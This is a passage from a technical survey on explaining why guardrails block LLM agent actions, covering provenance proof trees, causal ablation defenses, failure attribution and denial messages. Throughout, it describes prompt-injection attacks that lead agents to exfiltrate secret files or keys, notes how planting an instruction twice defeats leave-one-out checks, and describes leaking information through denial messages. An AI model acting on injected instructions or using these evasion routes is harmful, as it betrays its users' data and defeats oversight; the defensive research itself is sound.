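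FORGE's `DependsOn` facts and the survey's Depend-on link have similar names but different meanings. FORGE's facts belong in the first row, because they record that a model call used one message and generated another. The survey's link has a stronger meaning, that the step would have been different without the item. Establishing that takes replay, ablation, fault injection or information-flow tracking.

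More detailed logs don't help explain why the agent acted, since even a token-by-token log records only what the model received and produced. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on making runs replayable. Without replay, they argue, auditors can reconstruct a run but can't claim that it would have gone differently under other conditions.

When asked for its reasons, the agent can only declare a link between a message and its action, and a model can cite a passage it didn't use. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a hijacked agent can invent a justification for a malicious tool call. The alternative is to change the model's input and observe what it does.

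### Running the model without a document

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, present a guardrail that does this at privileged actions, such as sending a message or writing a file. It scores the user's request and each untrusted tool result by leave-one-out ablation, which means removing one item at a time. For an action Y, a context C and an item X, the score is

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

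where P is the probability that the model produces the action. A high score means that the action becomes much less likely without X. CausalArmor divides each score by the length of the action in tokens, so that one cutoff can serve for long and short tool calls. By default, it flags any tool result that scores higher than the user's request. Commercial models usually don't provide the necessary probabilities, so a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, stands in for the agent's own.

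With invented probabilities, the test on the vendor email might look like this:

| Item removed | Probability of the email | Score, before dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | |
| e1, the user's request | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| e2, the vendor document | 0.006 | 4.61 |
| e3, the web page | 0.60 | 0 |

CausalArmor would flag only e2. A second model would then strip the instructions from the document, a placeholder would replace the agent's reasoning from that point on, and the agent would choose its action again.

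The two accounts also lead to different advice. Under the rules, lifting the block requires leaving out either the secret file or both untrusted sources. Judging by the ablation, the model would probably never have attempted the email without the vendor document, so a user who didn't want an outside email only has to remove the planted instruction. If the user did want one, they still have to leave out the secret file or both untrusted sources, because R5 blocks the email whatever prompted it.

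Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 injection tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. Averaged over the models and attacks, 0.29% of attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 75.1% of tasks without attacks. In DoomArena, a harder test with 115 retail tasks, the attacker is another model that reads the conversation and rewrites the product catalog. CausalArmor reduced attack success against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, while task completion without attacks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

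These figures measure how well the guardrail stops attacks, not how accurate its explanations are. A guardrail that cleaned every document could also stop most attacks without identifying which document was responsible. On AgentDojo, the injected text typically outscored the user's request when an attack succeeded, which gives the explanations some direct support. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) attributes actions to individual sentences as well as whole steps, which would help a reviewer find the planted instruction inside a long document. Its test set has only eight trajectories, all built for the test.

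### When one deletion misleads

Leave-one-out ablation can miss a cause when another source would produce the same action. Suppose the vendor document and the web page both contain the planted instruction. Removing either one lowers the probability of the email from 0.60 to only 0.58, while removing both lowers it to 0.005. Each source scores 0.03, below the user's 0.18, so the default test flags neither and the email goes out.

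Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss effects that appear only when several items change together. They argue that instructions in natural language tend to concentrate their influence in one place, and they report good results against attacks spread over several turns. For the remaining cases, they suggest testing groups of items with Shapley values. An item's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the items could be added. In this example, each source gets

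½·[(0.58 − 0.005) + (0.60 − 0.58)] ≈ 0.30

so neither escapes notice. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a Shapley estimator in this way for interactions between an agent's steps. The exact calculation requires testing every subset of the items, and 20 items have more than a million subsets, so in practice the values have to be estimated from samples.

Deleting a document can also remove facts that the agent needs. The agent can't summarize a vendor document it hasn't seen, so its behavior may change for reasons unrelated to any planted instruction. AttriGuard instead rewrites external content to weaken its commands while keeping its facts, then runs the agent again to check whether it still proposes the same tool call. It keeps the earlier history the same in both runs to prevent unrelated differences, and it counts a call with the same intent as a match even if the wording differs. He et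 al. tested four models on two benchmarks. No standard attack succeeded, task completion fell by about 3%, and token use roughly doubled. Attackers who knew the defense and optimized against it succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against the other defenses.

A document can also keep influencing the agent after it is removed. Suppose the agent read the vendor document and wrote, "Next, I will email the file to the auditor." Removing only the document leaves this plan in the history. The model may still follow the plan, in which case the ablation would give the document a low score. Kim and colleagues found evidence of this problem. When they stopped hiding the agent's earlier reasoning, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

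The planted instruction may even be the reason the agent opened the secret file. Editing the history just before the email can't reveal this, because by then the agent has already read the file. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes the direct effect of what an agent sees at one step from the total effect of an earlier event. Measuring the vendor document's total effect requires going back to just before the agent read it and rerunning everything from there.

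### A cause is not a violation

Even a correct account of what influenced an action doesn't show whether the action was permitted. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice. In one version the user supplies Alice's account number, and in the other a banking tool looks it up. The transfer is identical and equally authorized in both, but it depends more on a tool result in the second.

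They built 24 matched cases of this kind and scored them with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's method, because its code was not available. Moving the needed value from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both scoring models, shifting the score by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Switching to an unauthorized action, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice, shifted the score by only 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. With the cutoff set so that it flagged no authorized action, the score caught 25.0% of the unauthorized ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

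In the same study's matched tests, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In complete runs where external text conflicted with the user's request, it cut the rate of unauthorized outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%. Causal tests can therefore work as a defense even though their scores don't measure authorization.

The reverse error is also possible. If the user had asked the agent to email the secret file to a stranger, an ablation would show that the user's request caused the email and would show no sign of an injection. R5 would still block the email if anything untrusted was in the context.

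### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Developers have a similar problem when an agent fails at a task and they want to know which step to fix. The easiest method is to have a language model read the transcript and name the step. *AgenTracer*, first released in 2025, reports that the leading reasoning models of the time were generally less than 10% accurate at this. *AgenTracer* creates training examples by replaying runs and injecting faults, then trains a small model on them. On the benchmark Who&When, that model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%.

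A benchmark for this task needs failures with known causes. *Who&When Pro* (2026) provides 12,326 of them, drawn from 26 existing benchmarks. It replays the first part of a successful run exactly, injects one failure, and lets the run continue, so the step where the failure began is known. Naturally occurring failures may be messier, with several steps where a different action could have saved the run.

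Other methods test the suspected step directly. *DoVer* (2025) tests each attribution by intervening in the run. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose K corrections to a step, then reruns everything after that step. The step scores 1 if any correction leads to success and 0 otherwise.

That score can be high by chance, even for a step that didn't cause the failure. If an agent succeeds in one out of five reruns without any correction, an unrelated step has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of scoring 1 when K = 5. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids relying on a single lucky run by resampling a step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its published validation uses synthetic examples with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unclear.

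Replay also has to reproduce the original situation, which is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a language model. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and at a 20% failure rate, 20 did. The snapshots had omitted the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. Five copies of the same snapshot always agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. The final grades never changed either, so checking only the outcomes would also have missed it.

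The blocked email is easier to test, at least for direct effects. Because FORGE stopped the action, a reviewer can repeat the last model call without running any tools. This requires the exact messages, the model version and its settings. Hosted models can give different answers to the same input, so the reviewer should run both the original and the edited context several times. If the model proposes the email in 12 of 20 runs with the original context, 11 of 20 without e3 and none of 20 without e2, the results suggest that e2, the vendor document, led the model to propose it. Replacing a document with harmless text of the same length is a better test than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the context.

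### Should a guardrail drop links that had no effect?

If an ablation indicates that the web page did not influence the email, deleting d3, the fact that the email may depend on the page, would leave an explanation that names only the document that mattered. Removing such links would also reduce needless blocks, which can be a serious problem.

Palumbo and colleagues measured that cost on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent. One policy forbade consequential tool calls whenever the context contained untrusted content. A finer policy checked whether the user had requested the action's effect and whether its destination came from an acceptable source. In every configuration shown here, the agent also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results:

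| Policy | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Based on the whole context | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Based on the action and its arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The finer policy nearly doubled task completion with almost the same security. Both policies used FORGE's event graph, so the improvement came from more specific rules rather than from deleting links.

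Deleting links is much riskier. When both sources contain the planted instruction, each has almost no effect on its own. A guardrail that tested them separately and deleted both links would find no taint and let the secret file go. An attacker could create this situation on purpose by planting the instruction twice. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that defenses such as CausalArmor are heuristic and can't guarantee that an agent complies with a policy. FORGE's guarantee depends on having every relevant link, and an extra link can't hide a violation of the toxic-flow rules. (An extra link can hide one under a rule that looks for an approval, because it could make an unrelated approval appear to cover the action.)

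An ablation is better used to annotate the explanation after the verdict. For the vendor email, a report could state that either untrusted source was enough for the rule to block it, and that in repeated tests only removing the vendor document stopped the model from trying to send it. An auditor checking the block needs only the first finding. A security team deciding which document to quarantine needs the second, and a developer trying to make the agent more resistant may also need a replay that starts before the agent read the document.

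## What do guardrails report today when they block an action?

Most of the denial messages that guardrails return today are a sentence that the policy's author wrote in advance, which at best identifies the rule that fired. For the blocked vendor email, query provenance could also supply the facts that satisfied the rule and the events behind those facts.

### Messages written in advance

When FORGE blocks an action a, the algorithm in Palumbo and colleagues' paper returns `DenialTrace(E, a)`, where E is the set of all facts that the rules derived. The name suggests a derivation, but the paper doesn't define the function. The denials it prints combine the name of the tool or web address with prepared text. After a toxic-flow block, the agent receives the tool name `send_email` and this reason:

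```
Blocked: Action would exfiltrate sensitive data influenced by untrusted input
```

It also receives a suggestion not to email external addresses. The reason paraphrases rule R5 without identifying the untrusted source or the secret file.

The text comes from comments that the policy's author attaches to a rule. *Policy Walkthrough* has this example, given here with shorter conditions:

```
// @suggestion: Consider adding travel insurance
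// @deny_message: Cannot cancel without insurance unless you are a gold member
// @tool_pattern: cancel_reservation
Unauthorized(a) :- IsCancellation(a), LookedUp("insurance", "no"),
                   not LookedUp("membership", "gold").
```

SASY Labs' *How Enforcement Works*, part of the documentation for the software that hosts FORGE's code, shows the record the agent receives when this rule fires. It has three fields: `authorized` (false), `reasons` (the deny message), and `suggestions`. The record has no field for facts or events.

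A prepared message can be wrong about a particular case. As printed, the rule doesn't check that the insurance answer is for the reservation the agent wants to cancel. Suppose a customer isn't a gold member, and the agent looks up an uninsured reservation, then an insured one, and tries to cancel the insured one. Unless the software discards the earlier lookup, the rule fires, and the customer hears that an insured reservation has no insurance. A proof would include the lookup of the other reservation as a leaf, so a developer could find the mistake quickly.

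The software also has to choose which message to show. In the earlier PCAS version of their paper, Palumbo and colleagues choose it by comparing each rule's pattern with the blocked tool or web address. But *Policy Walkthrough* uses the same pattern for another rule, which blocks a cancellation if the agent hasn't looked up the reservation. The two rules can't both fire, so matching the tool name alone would give the agent at least one false reason. SASY Labs' examples show only the correct reason, so the current software must use more than the tool name, but it is unclear whether it computes a derivation.

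An engine that stores only the derived facts can still recover a proof. Code in rose-ash, a small software repository, does this for access-control rules in Datalog. Like Soufflé, it works backward from the denial. It has no stored heights, so it uses a depth limit to avoid looping forever. It returns the proof with the denial. FORGE's `DenialTrace` receives the derived facts, so it would need only the rules to run such a search.

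FORGE sometimes finds a more specific reason for a block than it reports. In Palumbo and colleagues' coding demonstration, the monitor blocks a push after finding one edit without a passing security scan, but its message to the agent says only that unscanned edits exist and suggests scanning all recent changes. That works well when one scan covers everything, but it doesn't help a developer who thought an earlier scan had covered that edit.

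SASY Labs' *Claude Code has your shell. What's watching it?* describes a similar case with sasy-guard, which checks the tool calls of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. An agent reads an API key from a `.env` file, edits a script, and runs a network command that sends the key to a server. Nothing in the command's text looks secret. sasy-guard traces the command back through the event graph to the point where the agent read `.env`, blocks the command, and returns the name of a rule group, such as `toxic_flow`, as the reason.

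The name "toxic flow" has two meanings within SASY's own software. In SASY Labs' *Enforce Policy on Claude Code*, the `toxic_flow` rule group covers outbound commands while a secret is in context, and a separate group, `exfil`, covers them while untrusted web content is in context. In FORGE's policy, a toxic flow requires both a secret and untrusted web content in context. A report should therefore give the policy and its version along with the rule's name.

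A developer can look for the missing details afterward in SASY's event graph, which records every tool call, decision and result. SASY's documentation suggests querying the graph for the data that influenced a decision, but narrowing the query's output to the events that the denial used still requires a derivation.

### Matched values and highlighted text

Invariant Labs' guardrails use rules that look like Python and match patterns of events. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Agent Stack*, which documents an older release, has an example in which an agent reads an inbox containing an attacker's message and then emails the attacker. The rule forbids emailing anyone except Peter after reading the inbox. It begins with this condition:

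```
(call: ToolCall) -> (call2: ToolCall)
```

The arrow means that data from the first call can flow into the second. The printed violation contains the rule's message and `call=call2`, which identifies the email. It leaves out `call`, which read the inbox, although the rule required both calls.

The rule's author can choose which values to attach. In another of the stack's examples, the violation includes the outgoing email and the sender of the message that the agent read. For simple flow rules like these, the matched variables already form a complete event witness, if we take the flow as given, and the software could return all of them automatically. But a match for R5 in FORGE contains derived facts such as `Tainted(e5)`, which someone still has to trace back to their sources.

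The example on Invariant Labs' *Invariant Guardrails* page for version 0.3.5 prints even less. Its rule blocks an email if the agent has already read a website that a prompt-injection classifier flags at a threshold of 0.7. The printed result contains only the rule's message, without the website's text or the classifier's score.

The software does keep track of where a match occurred. Invariant Labs' trace viewer, Explorer, marks the range of characters where each guardrail violation occurred in the recorded run. The company's testing library locates test failures in a similar way. In one test, a user asks about the weather in Paris and the agent replies with the weather in London. The terminal output points to the agent's reply, and Explorer can mark the exact words that made the test fail.

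Buneman, Khanna and Tan call this kind of record where-provenance, which traces a value in an answer to its place in the source data. It suits rules that search for a particular name or phrase. In the vendor email example, however, FORGE may treat the document as untrusted because of its location. The fact `UntrustedInput(e2)` then applies to the whole document, and highlighting the planted instruction would wrongly suggest that the rule had detected it, when the rule never examined the text.

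### Explanations from authorization engines

Authorization engines decide whether a user may perform an operation in an application, and their developers also have to explain unexpected refusals. *How We Built an Interactive Debugger for Our Datalog-Inspired Logic Language* describes Oso's attempts to do this. Oso's rule language, Polar, might derive `allow` from `has_permission`, and `has_permission` from `has_role`. Oso's first tool, Explain, showed the relevant data and the rule closest to it, here `has_role`. It left out the steps above that rule, and Oso's engineers found that the mistakes were often in the intermediate steps.

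FORGE's messages and Explain show opposite ends of a proof tree. For the vendor email, FORGE's message describes R5 at the root, while a report in the style of Explain would show the facts at the leaves, that the document is untrusted and the file is secret. Neither would show how the taint or the secret reached the email.

Oso's later tool, the Policy Debugger, lets developers follow the complete path, including branches that failed. It displays a tree that alternates between the rules that could establish a fact, any one of which is enough, and the conditions of a single rule, all of which must hold. In Oso's example, Alice should be able to read a resource called `bar` because she can read another resource, `foo`, but her request fails. The tree shows that she has permission to read `foo` but that the fact linking `bar` to `foo` is missing.

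Developers open this tree one branch at a time. Oso engineer Vijay Ramamurthy explains that with most customers' policies, building the whole tree in advance would never finish, because recursion makes it infinite. A guardrail that needs only one proof doesn't have this problem, since every derived fact has a finite proof tree. Oso's toolkit also saves a snapshot of the facts with each logged request, so a developer can rerun the decision on the same data.

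Cedar, Amazon's authorization language, returns the identifiers of the policies that determined a decision. If several policies forbid a request, the response lists all of them. If the request is denied only because no policy permits it, the list is empty. Cedar policies don't derive facts for one another, so an identifier is enough to find the complete rule, but it doesn't show which data satisfied that rule.

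Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, can print each step of its evaluation. Manetu's *Debugging Policies*, a guide to an engine built on it, shows output that gives each step's line number and a label such as `Eval`, `Unify` or `Redo`. `Unify` means the engine is trying to match two values, and `Redo` means it is going back to try another possibility.

### A log of attempts is not a proof

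The word "trace" means different things in different software. In *GuardrailTrace*, a page in the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock AI service, it means a record of whether the guardrail intervened and how it assessed the model's input and output. In Open Policy Agent, it means a log of what the engine tried during evaluation. Neither is a proof, which contains only facts and rule applications sufficient for the result.

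Suppose an engine starts from `Deny(e5)`, works backward through the rules in order, and stops at the first proof it finds. Its evaluation log for the vendor email might look like this:

```
R5  Deny(e5)
    ExternalSend(e5)              found
    Tainted(e5)
      R1  UntrustedInput(e5)      not found
      R2  DependsOn(e5, e2)       found
          R1  UntrustedInput(e2)  found
    HasSecret(e5)
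      R3  SensitiveInput(e5)      not found
      R4  DependsOn(e5, e2)       found
          R3  SensitiveInput(e2)  not found
          R4  DependsOn(e2, any)  not found
      R4  DependsOn(e5, e3)       found
          R3  SensitiveInput(e3)  not found
          R4  DependsOn(e3, any)  not found
      R4  DependsOn(e5, e4)       found
          R3  SensitiveInput(e4)  found
```

The engine makes 13 lookups, and the proof uses the results of five. Of the other eight, six return nothing and two return dependencies that don't lead to a secret. If the engine tried 100 more harmless events before reaching the secret file, each would add at least three lookups, but the proof would still have five leaves.

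The log is longer, but it is also incomplete. It mentions the web page, e3, only where the engine looked for a secret. The engine had already found the taint through the vendor document, so it never checked whether the page was untrusted. A reader who searched for e3 would find only failed checks and might conclude that the page was harmless. To find every minimal witness, the engine would have to keep searching after its first success.

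A log is more useful when there is no proof to show, such as when FORGE blocks an action by default because no rule allows it. Logs also help developers find slow rules.

*assay-core 2.10.0*, a software library that checks sequences of tool calls, records the rules it evaluated at each step and keeps a separate list of the rules that blocked something. It checks some conditions only at the end of a run and attaches any violation of those to the last step, so a reader could easily blame that step for something that should have happened much earlier.

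The following table compares the reports by the questions they answer. The authorization engines check a request against stored data, so they have no agent events to report.

| Report | Which rule? | Which facts? | Which events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASY's denial record | the author's message | none, apart from what the message mentions | none in the record |
| sasy-guard's reason | the rule group | none | none |
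| Invariant's older violation | the author's message | values the author attached | events the author attached |
| Invariant's Explorer | the violation | the highlighted text | its position in the trace |
| Oso's Explain | the rule closest to the data | the matching data | not applicable |
| Oso's Policy Debugger | every rule on the open branch | facts found and missing | not applicable |
| Cedar's response | the determining policies | none | not applicable |
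| Open Policy Agent's trace | every rule it tried | every match it tried | not applicable |

None of these reports explains why the model attempted the action.

### Three reports on the blocked email

A user, a developer and the agent itself need different parts of the explanation. For the user, one sentence could say:

> The agent can't send this email outside the company because it has read a secret file and untrusted material. A new run could send an external email if it didn't read the secret file, or if it read neither the vendor document nor the web page.

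The advice comes from the removal sets {e4} and {e2, e3}. A real report would use the file names. The guardrail should also run the whole policy on the shortened record before offering this advice, in case another rule would still block the email.

SASY already returns a reason and a suggestion in plain language. The proposal is to calculate the suggestion from the facts of the run. A policy author can't write that kind of suggestion in advance, because they don't know how many untrusted sources the agent will read.

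For the developer, the report could be a proof tree with the position of each rule and the source of each base fact. If the five toxic-flow rules were lines 1 to 5 of a file called `policy.dl`, it would look like this:

```
Deny(e5)                     policy.dl:5
├─ ExternalSend(e5)          e5, recipient's address
├─ Tainted(e5)               policy.dl:2
│  ├─ DependsOn(e5, e2)      event graph
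│  └─ Tainted(e2)            policy.dl:1
│     └─ UntrustedInput(e2)  e2, whole document
└─ HasSecret(e5)             policy.dl:4
   ├─ DependsOn(e5, e4)      event graph
   └─ HasSecret(e4)          policy.dl:3
      └─ SensitiveInput(e4)  e4, whole file

Also sufficient: e3 (web page) in place of e2
```

Most of the parts exist in separate products. Soufflé can rebuild a proof tree on request, Oso's debugger and Open Policy Agent show rule positions, and Explorer can mark text in an agent's trace. Combining them in one report for an agent guardrail is a proposal. So is the last line, a warning to the developer that removing the vendor document won't be enough.

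The agent needs a record that a program can read. This version keeps the three fields of SASY's record and adds five:

```
{
  "authorized": false,
  "reasons": ["External email after secret and untrusted input"],
  "suggestions": ["Start a new run without e4, or without e2 and e3"],
  "action": "e5",
  "rule": "R5",
  "policy_version": "toxic-flow-1",
  "one_from_each": [["e5"], ["e4"], ["e2", "e3"]],
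  "fixable_in_this_run": false
}
```

SASY has shipped the first three fields, and the other five are a proposal. An agent that supports only the existing fields could ignore the rest.

The field `one_from_each` is the factored polynomial e5·e4·(e2 + e3) written as lists. Taking one event from each list gives a witness, and removing every event in any one list lifts the block. The format stays short in longer runs. In the earlier case of ten untrusted pages and five secret files, three lists totaling 16 events would replace the 50 witnesses. Policies whose polynomials don't factor this way would need separate lists of witnesses and removal sets.

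The last field shows whether trying again could help. It is false here because the agent can't unread the secret file or the untrusted sources. It would be true for a push blocked for lack of a security scan, because the agent can run the scan and push again. The record refers to events by their labels because quoting the vendor document could expose the model to the planted instruction again.

For the toxic-flow rules, a guardrail can fill in the lists without constructing any proofs. The untrusted list contains every event in the email's backward slice with an `UntrustedInput` fact, and the secret list contains every event there with a `SensitiveInput` fact. FORGE already has the backward slice and both kinds of fact when it decides.

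## Does an explanation help, and what can it give away?

Tracing a block back to the facts behind it is only worth the effort if it helps, for instance, the agent correct its call or a developer find a faulty rule. But the explanation may also contain facts that its reader isn't supposed to have.

### Agents after a block

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, each four times with FORGE and four times without it. All the agents had the company's policy in their prompts, and those with FORGE also received a prepared message after each block.

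The table groups the task-model pairs by whether FORGE blocked anything in the four trials it monitored.

| Pairs | Number | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE | All four trials succeeded, without | All four trials succeeded, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, some call blocked | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% | 6.1% | 51.5% |
| Airline, nothing blocked | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 72.6% | 71.8% |
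| Retail, some call blocked | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% | 48.6% | 66.7% |
| Retail, nothing blocked | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% | 78.1% | 76.7% |

The gains after a block are large, but the experiment can't show that the messages caused them, because every block came with a message. The block alone can also produce a success. τ²-Bench scores airline tasks by the final database state and by any facts the agent had to give the customer. Of the 93 airline calls that FORGE blocked, 42 were attempts to cancel ineligible reservations. If the right outcome is no cancellation, blocking the call leaves the database correct even if the agent ignores the message.

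In the drug-safety study, the agents recovered from all 40 blocks and reached the right answer in all 15 trials. They were also right in all 15 trials without FORGE, but made 40 unauthorized queries. Recovering from the blocks lengthened the average trial from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. The denial message contained the remedy, an instruction to call the approval tool repeatedly until it granted access. The study therefore shows that a GPT-4.1 agent can follow such an instruction, but not whether it could have worked out the remedy from the reason alone.

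### Changing only the message

A fairer test keeps the policy the same and varies what the agent receives after a block. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran one in *LEANGUARD*, using a guardrail whose rules they wrote in Lean. Five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 τ²-Bench tasks. In one condition, a blocked agent received only a notice that the call had not run. In the other, it received the failed rules, the supporting evidence and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

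| Result | Bare denial | Rules, evidence and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions blocked | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions later completed properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Denials followed by the same call and another denial | 30% | 22% |
| Task success | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The fuller message clearly reduced pointless repetition. It's also unlikely that the rise in properly completed actions was due to chance (p = 0.02), but the two-point rise in task success could have been (p = 0.13). Each condition had 1,390 runs, and it would take about 8,000 to reliably detect a two-point gain if the runs were independent. Without the guardrail, the agents succeeded 72.7% of the time.

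Even a perfect explanation could have helped only some of these runs succeed. Sankar and colleagues classified 1,613 policy denials from both conditions by the fix they needed. In 344 cases there was nothing to fix, because the agent had already done the action or the policy didn't allow it. The agent's best response to those denials is to stop, but a task-success score may not reward it for stopping promptly.

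*MetaPermit* (2026) compares three kinds of denial in a guardrail where a language model labels each proposed call and fixed rules decide whether to allow it. The test used 70 prompt-injection cases and one model, MiniMax-M2.7. The agent completed the user's task in 42 cases when denials explained the failed condition, 37 when they said only "Tool call denied", and 35 when they gave no message. Of the runs with at least one denial, 56% had another with the explanation, compared with 70% with the generic message and 77% with no message. Two attacks succeeded when denials gave no message, and none succeeded in the other conditions. A difference of five tasks in 70 between the explanation and the generic message is weak evidence by itself, though the drop in repeated denials matches the result from LeanGuard.

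Neither experiment tested a minimal witness or a removal set. The closest is LeanGuard's repair tool, which searches for a small change to a blocked call and proves that the policy would allow the new version. It found a repair for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong argument values, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran the search after the experiment, so no agent received a repair, and it is still unknown whether computed advice works better than a prepared hint.

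Research on ordinary tool failures gives some reason to be cautious about longer messages. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) compares raw database errors with guidance that a language model wrote for each error. The guidance improved exact-match accuracy by only about one percentage point, and most of the recovery came from detecting the failure and trying again. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), replacing a generic warning with a situation-specific explanation slightly helped one model and made another substantially worse.

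The placement of an explanation also affects how well it works. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave 13 open models the same guidance in different parts of the conversation. Llama models often kept making futile calls when the software removed the failed call from the history. Keeping the failed call and putting the guidance in a new user turn avoided this, although that arrangement wasn't best for every model. Keeping the failed call may also hurt very small models. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models became more likely to repeat a failed call when the transcript included the call and its error, mainly because they could copy the call's text.

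A user turn also carries more authority than a tool result. If a guardrail quoted the vendor document in a denial sent as a user turn, it would give the planted instruction more authority. Woo and colleagues mention this risk but didn't test it. Referring to events by label instead of quoting them avoids it.

### Wrong rule, wrong fact or justified block

A developer looking at a block needs to know whether to change the policy, correct the data or leave both alone. If the block seems wrong, they can use the proof tree to find the cause. They check the premises of the denial, and if one is false, they check that fact's premises, and so on down the tree. The tree is finite, so the search ends either at a false base fact or at a false derived fact whose premises are all true, in which case the rule that derived it is at fault. Logic programmers call this procedure declarative debugging.

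Take the earlier rule for recognizing secrets, which marks a message as secret if it names a customer and contains an account number. Suppose the guardrail blocks an invoice that the agent tries to email to a customer after reading something untrusted. The diagnosis depends on what the number in the invoice really is:

| The number | First error in the proof | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| An order number | `HasAccountNumber` is false | Wrong fact |
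| The company's own published account | `HasSecret` is false, though both its premises are true | Wrong rule |
| The customer's private account | None | Justified block |

All three proofs look the same. The developer has to judge each step, which requires knowing what each predicate is supposed to mean. A comment above `HasSecret` stating its intended meaning would help more here than a longer trace.

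Faulty rules can also let actions through, and then there is no denial to explain. In SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.7 translated the airline's written policy into Datalog ten times, five times from the original text and five from paraphrases. In one test, a customer asks to cancel a basic-economy reservation after the agent has looked up the customer's business-class reservation. Only the business-class reservation qualifies for cancellation. Nine of the ten translations contained a permission that wasn't tied to a particular reservation, so looking up the business-class reservation allowed the agent to cancel the basic-economy one. The hand-tuned policy passed this test in all five trials.

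As with the mismatched insurance lookup, a proof would expose the mistake, but here the proof has to show why permission was granted. A debugging tool should therefore explain permissions as well as denials.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also automatically translates the written specifications of an agent's skills (packages of instructions and tools) into rules about the order of calls and the flow of values between them. A constraint solver checks each call. If the call breaks a rule, the solver returns a set of conflicting statements, called an unsatisfiable core, which VIGIL uses to identify the call at fault.

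In one example, a skill estimates how a car's camera has moved, and a second skill uses the estimate to pick out moving objects. The specification requires the estimate to be validated first, but the agent skips that step. The final output passes a later format check, so a developer reading the log might think the estimate had been validated. The core points to the step that used the unvalidated estimate.

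On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations, and 10.4% of its alarms were false. A mistranslated rule can produce a false alarm with a valid core, because the call does conflict with the compiled rule. The developer can find the error only by comparing that rule with the sentence it came from, so a report should show the two side by side. Sometimes the original specification is wrong. Li and colleagues checked 216 runs of published skills and found 34 violations, one of which exposed a defect in how NVIDIA's specifications fitted together, which the maintainer acknowledged.

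These figures measure detection. They don't show that a core or a proof tree helps a developer find a mistake faster than reading the log would.

### Testing explanations on people

None of the experiments above had people read the explanations, and an agent's response to a denial is poor evidence of how a person would respond. People get annoyed, ask colleagues for help and sometimes look for a way around the control. They may also accept a wrong block because a detailed proof makes it look authoritative. The removal-set message for users and the annotated proof tree for developers are reasonable designs, but neither has a measured benefit.

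A useful study would randomly assign people different explanations of the same block. One group might get a bare refusal, another the rule, another one witness and another the removal sets. Participants would then predict whether a changed run would be allowed. This would test whether a single witness misleads people about what to change. Some of the blocks should be mistakes, so the study also measures whether people notice them. To test the effect of length separately, the researchers could add true but unnecessary facts to the same explanation.

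### What a denial gives away

A denial can leak information even if nobody reads the protected data. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that follows a planted instruction to open a protected system file. The guardrail blocks the call. If it returns "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent learns that the file exists and can email that fact to the attacker. The email contains nothing from the file, so a system that tracks only returned data does not detect the leak. An attacker who repeats this with many file names can map what the organization protects.

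Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records each denial, links it to the agent's next tool call, and blocks any call that such a link leads to. In the paper's tests, ARM stopped the one constructed attack of this kind, which a simpler version of the monitor allowed. But the link is based only on timing, and Chinaei acknowledges that it can flag harmless calls. If the rule had applied to every call in the drug-safety study, it would have blocked the correct response to a denial, which was to call the approval tool immediately.

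A Datalog guardrail could use a narrower rule, recording the denial message as its own event and marking that event as `SensitiveInput` whenever the message reveals something confidential. R4 would then carry that mark to later events. If the agent tried to email the result outside the company, R5 would block it, because the planted instruction had already tainted the context. A request for approval would still go through, since it isn't an external send.

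Another defense is to return the same message for a missing file and a forbidden one. This hides whether the file exists, but an agent that mistyped a file name can no longer tell that the name was wrong. It will probably repeat more calls, as with the bare denials in the LeanGuard and MetaPermit experiments.

The explanation can be the most revealing part of a guardrail's response. In FORGE's shared-assistant study, the policy was meant to keep Alex's manager from learning why Alex was absent. If a more precise guardrail returned a message to the manager's agent that a reply had been blocked "for medical reasons", the manager would learn the reason for the absence.

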